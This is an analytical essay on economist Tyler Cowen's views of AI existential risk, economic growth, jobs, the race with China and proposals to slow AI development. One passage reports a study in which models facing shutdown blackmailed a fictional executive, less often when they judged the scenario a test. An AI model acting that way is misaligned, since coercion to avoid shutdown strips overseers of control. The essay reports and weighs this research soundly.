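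In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

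Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of AI doom.) In one of their examples the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction is 45% if risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.)

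The very low figures depend on an easily missed assumption about how much people consume now. In Growiec and Prettner's model, life is worth nothing at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and its value rises from there towards a ceiling if risk aversion is above 1. All three results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so they are already almost at the ceiling and AI can add hardly any value to their lives. If they instead consume 100 times the minimum, like someone who spends $50,000 a year in a world where $500 is just enough to live on, the tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 is about 6%, more than twenty times as high. Readers can find this weak point only because Growiec and Prettner wrote their assumptions down, which is the best argument for Cowen's demand.

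None of these papers shows that the risk is high, which is what he originally asked for. Jones's calculations concern how much risk to accept and how much to spend on reducing it. Growiec and Prettner explicitly decline to predict the probability of doom, since there are no precedents or close analogies to infer it from. They do give a formula for it:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The four inputs are the chances that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over decision-making, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals that start out right later go wrong and can't be corrected. With different inputs, Growiec and Prettner get results from 0.01%, close to the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 95% for Yudkowsky. Setting every input to one half gives 19%, and they label this case "Radically Agnostic". In March, Cowen described his own position in nearly the same words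 and called extinction a distant possibility.

### Evidence on one link in the chain

Researchers can test parts of the chain against data, though not the whole. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 leading models control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is going to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

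The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. The models may also have guessed that the situation was artificial. In a version where Claude first considered whether it was being tested, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The high rates therefore don't measure how often a deployed model would behave this way, but they show that models trained to be helpful can act against the people in charge of them to avoid being switched off, which critics in early 2023 could still dismiss as speculation.

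This bears mainly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises and hardly at all on the fifth, since threatening one executive in a simulation is very far from permanently disempowering humanity.

### Can Cowen call the future unpredictable and still demand a model of it?

A commenter on the same forum post, who had a low opinion of AI risk research, also objected to Cowen's challenge. The commenter wrote that with so much uncertainty about where the technology leads, any mathematical model would be pure "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Hayek, whose Nobel lecture was titled *The Pretence of Knowledge*, so the objection came from Cowen's own intellectual tradition. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, an honest model of them is impossible, and it seems unfair to fault the people who are worried for not having one.

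The best defence of Cowen is that his demand applies only to people who claim to know. A man who thinks horse races are unpredictable can still ask a tipster who is 90% sure of the winner to explain his method. If the tipster can't, he should be less sure. Likewise, anyone who puts the chance of doom at 80% or 99% is claiming to understand how the process works, and should be able to write it down for others to examine. Cowen can ask for a model while expecting that nobody will be able to produce one. His April post supports this reading, since he says a model should be possible "conditional on the more extreme views being correct".

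This defence works well against Yudkowsky but has little force against Carlsmith, who gave a modest figure, set out his premises and listed his doubts. One doubt, that the whole story feels like "a very specific way things could go", is close to Cowen's own. Carlsmith still thought it possible to do better than "brute agnosticism", because people bet on the future when they act, whether or not they make a forecast. Going ahead with AI is also a bet, and Cowen offered no model to support it.

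Another reply to Cowen describes an imaginary request, made ten million years ago, for a model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and for data to test it on. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The giant ground sloths of the Americas died out after people arrived, probably in part because people hunted them.

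## What did Cowen expect from AI, and was going ahead the right choice?

Cowen expected AI to change nearly everything, but slowly and without mass unemployment. EconTalk's description of the 2023 episode, which Cowen reprinted, has only one general sentence on industries and jobs. His forecasts were clearer when he returned to EconTalk in February 2026 and Roberts asked him whether most people would soon be unemployed and very poor.

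Cowen said there would be plenty of new jobs. AI needs a lot of energy, so energy companies will need more workers. AI will also suggest new drugs that somebody has to test. He expected more lawyers too, because governments will want humans to write the laws that AI must follow, though he wasn't sure this was good. These examples rest on Say's law, the idea that producing goods generates the income people use to buy them. It can fail if people hoard their money, but Cowen thought that implausible in a world full of new things to buy.

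Cowen expected some people to lose out, mainly well-paid professionals. He imagined a consulting partner on $1.4 million a year having to move to Houston to work for an energy company for $300,000. That would not be a tragedy, but such people have a lot of political influence and would hate it. His biggest worry was therefore that politics would get worse and damage the economy. He thought economists had much poorer models of politics than of markets. He advised young people to learn AI and look for "messy jobs", which mix many tasks and involve solving problems face to face. In ChinaTalk's *Tyler Cowen on AI and China*, he predicted that charisma would become more valuable and regurgitating information less so.

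### Why he expects slow growth

In *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen told Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana, why he expects AI's economic effects to come slowly. He thinks AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, raising the American rate from 2% to 2.5%. In his view, growth is limited by the need for people and institutions to learn to use the models, not by the models' quality. He estimates that 40% or more of the economy is "massively inefficient", including government, universities and much of health care. He expects that new companies will often have to replace old ones, which can take a generation, just as the shift to electricity took 40 years.

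Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, adds that the slow sectors tend to grow as a share of the economy. When machines make manufactured goods cheaper, people spend more of their income on services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity hardly rises. So the more AI raises productivity in the fast sectors, the more the slow ones limit overall growth.

History offers some support. According to Conversable Economist (2026), none of the big technologies of the past 150 years seems to have changed America's long-run growth rate, and the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%. By that standard, even Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth would be optimistic as a lasting increase.

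Yet he also told Hellermark that in 30 years people would feel they had lived in "two completely different worlds". An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for 30 years makes a country only about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. Cowen answers that growth figures leave out the most important gains. If someone invents a cure for pancreatic cancer, its price falls from infinity to an ordinary sum, and no statistician knows how to turn that into a growth rate.

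Hellermark objected that AI agents will eventually do whole jobs without a human to slow them down. Cowen accepted this for call centres, which he expects to be much more fully automated within ten years, but not for most of the economy in the next 20 or 30. His forecast is reasonable for hospitals and town halls, but it is much less reassuring about AI doom, because a few laboratories could build a dangerous system while hospitals were still using old technology. Laboratories depend largely on coding, where Cowen says the revolution has already arrived.

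Slow growth also reduces the economic loss from waiting. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, starting a year later leaves the economy only about 0.5% smaller. The loss of life could be much greater, since Cowen expects that within about 40 years AI will help cure nearly everything that kills people. But he also expects trials and regulatory review to take up much of that time, and both could continue for existing ideas while laboratories waited to train the next model.

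### Jobs in 2026

There was no mass unemployment in 2026. On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist John Cochrane put American unemployment at 4.1% and said AI was visible everywhere except in the productivity and labour statistics. His host, Ryan Bourne, mentioned Stanford research that found an apparent decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Bourne granted that this didn't prove AI was the cause, and Cochrane suspected that many graduates had studied the wrong things.

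The low unemployment rate fits Cowen's forecast that there would be plenty of jobs, but it only weakly supports it, since AI had barely begun to affect the economy. The Stanford finding fits less well with his example of a consulting partner, who already has a career and a large salary. If AI caused the decline, it has first hurt people trying to start a career.

In July 2026 Cowen signed a statement that is more alarming in tone than his interviews. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues released it through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full text and lists Cowen among the signatories, who included 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories agreed that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in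 far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI.

Cowen can sign that without contradicting himself on jobs, because displaced workers may find other work and "could" is not a forecast. In May, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had already summarised his view as a problem of adjustment rather than mass unemployment. It is harder to reconcile signing with his view on speed. Cowen uses electricity to argue that people will have time, but Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that electricity gave societies decades to adapt and AI might give them only a few years.

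The word "steer" is also surprising from Cowen, who complained in 2023 that people worried about AI were too willing to empower the state. Cochrane made almost the same complaint about the statement, asking how policymakers could steer something "before they have any idea what they're doing". Axios attributed the statement's broad support to the organisers keeping the text vague, which seems right. Another signatory, Daron Acemoglu, wants to redirect the industry away from AGI, and nothing suggests that Cowen agrees.

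### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen made his fullest case for going ahead in the March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution. He argued that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which the United States dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and no truly radical technology arrived. AI was now bringing radical change, and the wars or threats of war over Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance and safety. Since "ongoing stasis" was not an option, he thought the useful question was whether people would at least "get something" for the upheaval they would face anyway.

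Cowen expected great benefits from going ahead with AI. Intelligence would become cheap and widely available, and AI could help with other existential risks. America led in AI and could prolong its dominance by continuing. If it waited, it would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no chance of an international agreement, since governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also doubted that a civilisation too timid to deal with more intelligence would survive for long, with or without AI.

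Cowen's argument about stasis works against anyone who thinks stopping AI would bring back the 1990s, but the fact that one danger is unavoidable doesn't justify accepting another. Suppose the other threats to humanity add up to a 10% risk, and AI would cut that to 5% while adding a risk of its own. Going ahead then makes humanity safer only if AI's own risk is below about 5%. Cowen needed some idea of how large that risk was, but if AI is as unpredictable as he argued, he couldn't have one.

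Cowen also worried that the more people talked about doom, the more influence national security officials would gain over AI. In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he called the people who predict doom "de facto the greatest accelerationists", because those officials are unlikely to slow AI down. He argued that they "own" existential risk and foreign threats, just as voters associate certain issues with certain parties. He suggested that the worriers might do better to focus on copyright and libel.

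The historical evidence for this is fairly strong. Cowen quotes a LessWrong comment that credits people worried about alignment with a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But his own case for AI rests on American dominance and competition with China, which also gives security officials a reason to take charge. And more than three years of warnings had led to little government control by the time the historian Niall Ferguson surveyed the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Ferguson describes one race among companies and another between superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. He says the US government had resisted attempts by individual states to regulate AI and left the matter to Congress.

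### Mowshowitz's reply and a worked example

Mowshowitz answered the March post almost line by line. Cowen had raised the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replied that the journey was starting anyway. Mowshowitz said that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on aircraft safety and build a different plane. He had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he thought declaring an agreement with China impossible would make the race faster and less safe, and he wasn't convinced China could do much more than imitate American work.

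He was happy for people to use systems like GPT-4. But as he argued in his own EconTalk episode that August, people can support progress in general without supporting building AGI soon. Cowen's appeal to fire and the printing press supports technology in general, so it doesn't answer this objection.

Leopold Aschenbrenner sought a middle course in his reply on For Our Posterity. He compared the two camps to the people who wanted endless lockdowns during COVID and those who wanted to let the virus spread. Governments did better by developing vaccines quickly, and he wanted a similar crash programme for alignment. Cowen also supports alignment research, so they differ mainly over its scale and urgency.

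Mowshowitz illustrated the choice with numbers, though he stressed that he did not endorse them. In his example, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly, and a 75% chance if China builds it. On those figures America should go ahead, "with heavy hearts" and without pretending that the risk is close to zero.

Now add a third option, with invented figures. America seeks an agreement under which both countries slow down. If it succeeds, the risk falls to 20%. If it fails, China has taken the lead and the risk is 75%. With a probability p of agreement, the overall risk is:

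0.20p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.55p

This is below 50% when p is more than 0.25/0.55, or about 45%. Someone as pessimistic about diplomacy as Cowen should therefore race, and someone who thinks diplomacy has a better than even chance of success should negotiate.

Even if all three risks were 25 times smaller, at 2%, 3% and 0.8%, the required chance of agreement would still be 45%, so the answer doesn't depend on believing that the risk is huge. But other considerations, such as who governs the world afterwards, matter more when the risks are smaller. If survival under Chinese leadership is worth only 80% as much as survival otherwise, the required chance rises to 50% with the original risks.

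The choice depends most on how much harm a failed attempt would do. If America could negotiate for a while, give up and still build first at a risk of 55%, an agreement would need only a 14% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. Whether America could do that depends on how far ahead it is.

### How far ahead is America?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and in early December the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had the leading model among those whose weights anyone can download. So Mowshowitz underrated Chinese laboratories if he thought they would fall far behind. But if they keep up partly by learning from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

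Cowen's hopes for American influence also look less secure. On The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said the smartest AI systems were "very western" and that it would arguably be the biggest soft-power victory in history if everyone used them. But people who want a model they can download and adapt now have a good reason to choose a Chinese one.

Events have so far supported Cowen's view on international agreement. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control deal on AI. This doesn't prove that a deal was impossible, because governments that assume talks will fail have no reason to start them.

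### The proposals to slow down

By the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, was asking for a slowdown. In September he called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). At the end of November he published a plan for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, divides into five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

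On Cowen's growth forecast, a single 90-day delay would make the economy about 0.1% smaller. That is a small loss if the delay makes AI noticeably safer. The more serious objection is that repeated delays could use up a lead of only a few months over China if China did not delay too.

Amodei shares much of Cowen's reasoning. He thinks stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants to develop it more slowly, so it is possible to accept Cowen's premise about China without accepting his conclusion.

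Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the plan is too weak. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause research now to show that America is serious, and negotiate hard. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. In the worked example, he is trying to reduce the loss from failure to much less than 75%. This would work only if America could pause long enough to negotiate and still be ahead when it resumed.

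Amodei also delayed Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company gains little time by waiting alone, which supports both Cowen's doubts about unilateral restraint and Lifland's case for a wider agreement.

The American government has chosen a milder approach. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in December. These commitments are voluntary, don't require anyone to slow down, and give the state little new power, so Cowen's 2023 objection hardly applies to them. It applies much more to Amodei's legislation, which would let the government block risky training.

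The remarks by Cowen that come closest to these proposals are more general. According to the summary under the headline of his March 2026 column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, it is tempting for the government to slow AI down, but "our enemies won't". That summer, he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop AI or significantly slow it. Even if some AI companies went bankrupt, he argued, the technology would keep growing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. This argument is persuasive about investors losing money, but a law or treaty that limited training could also bind the companies that survived.

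EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) describes a 22 October post in which he defended light regulation. He thought America tends to overregulate once it starts, so a period of too little regulation did not worry him much, since overregulation would have "decades, maybe centuries" to even things out. This is sensible for harms that people can repair later, such as misleading advertisements or bad medical advice from chatbots. But stricter rules in 2050 would come too late to undo a permanent loss of human control.
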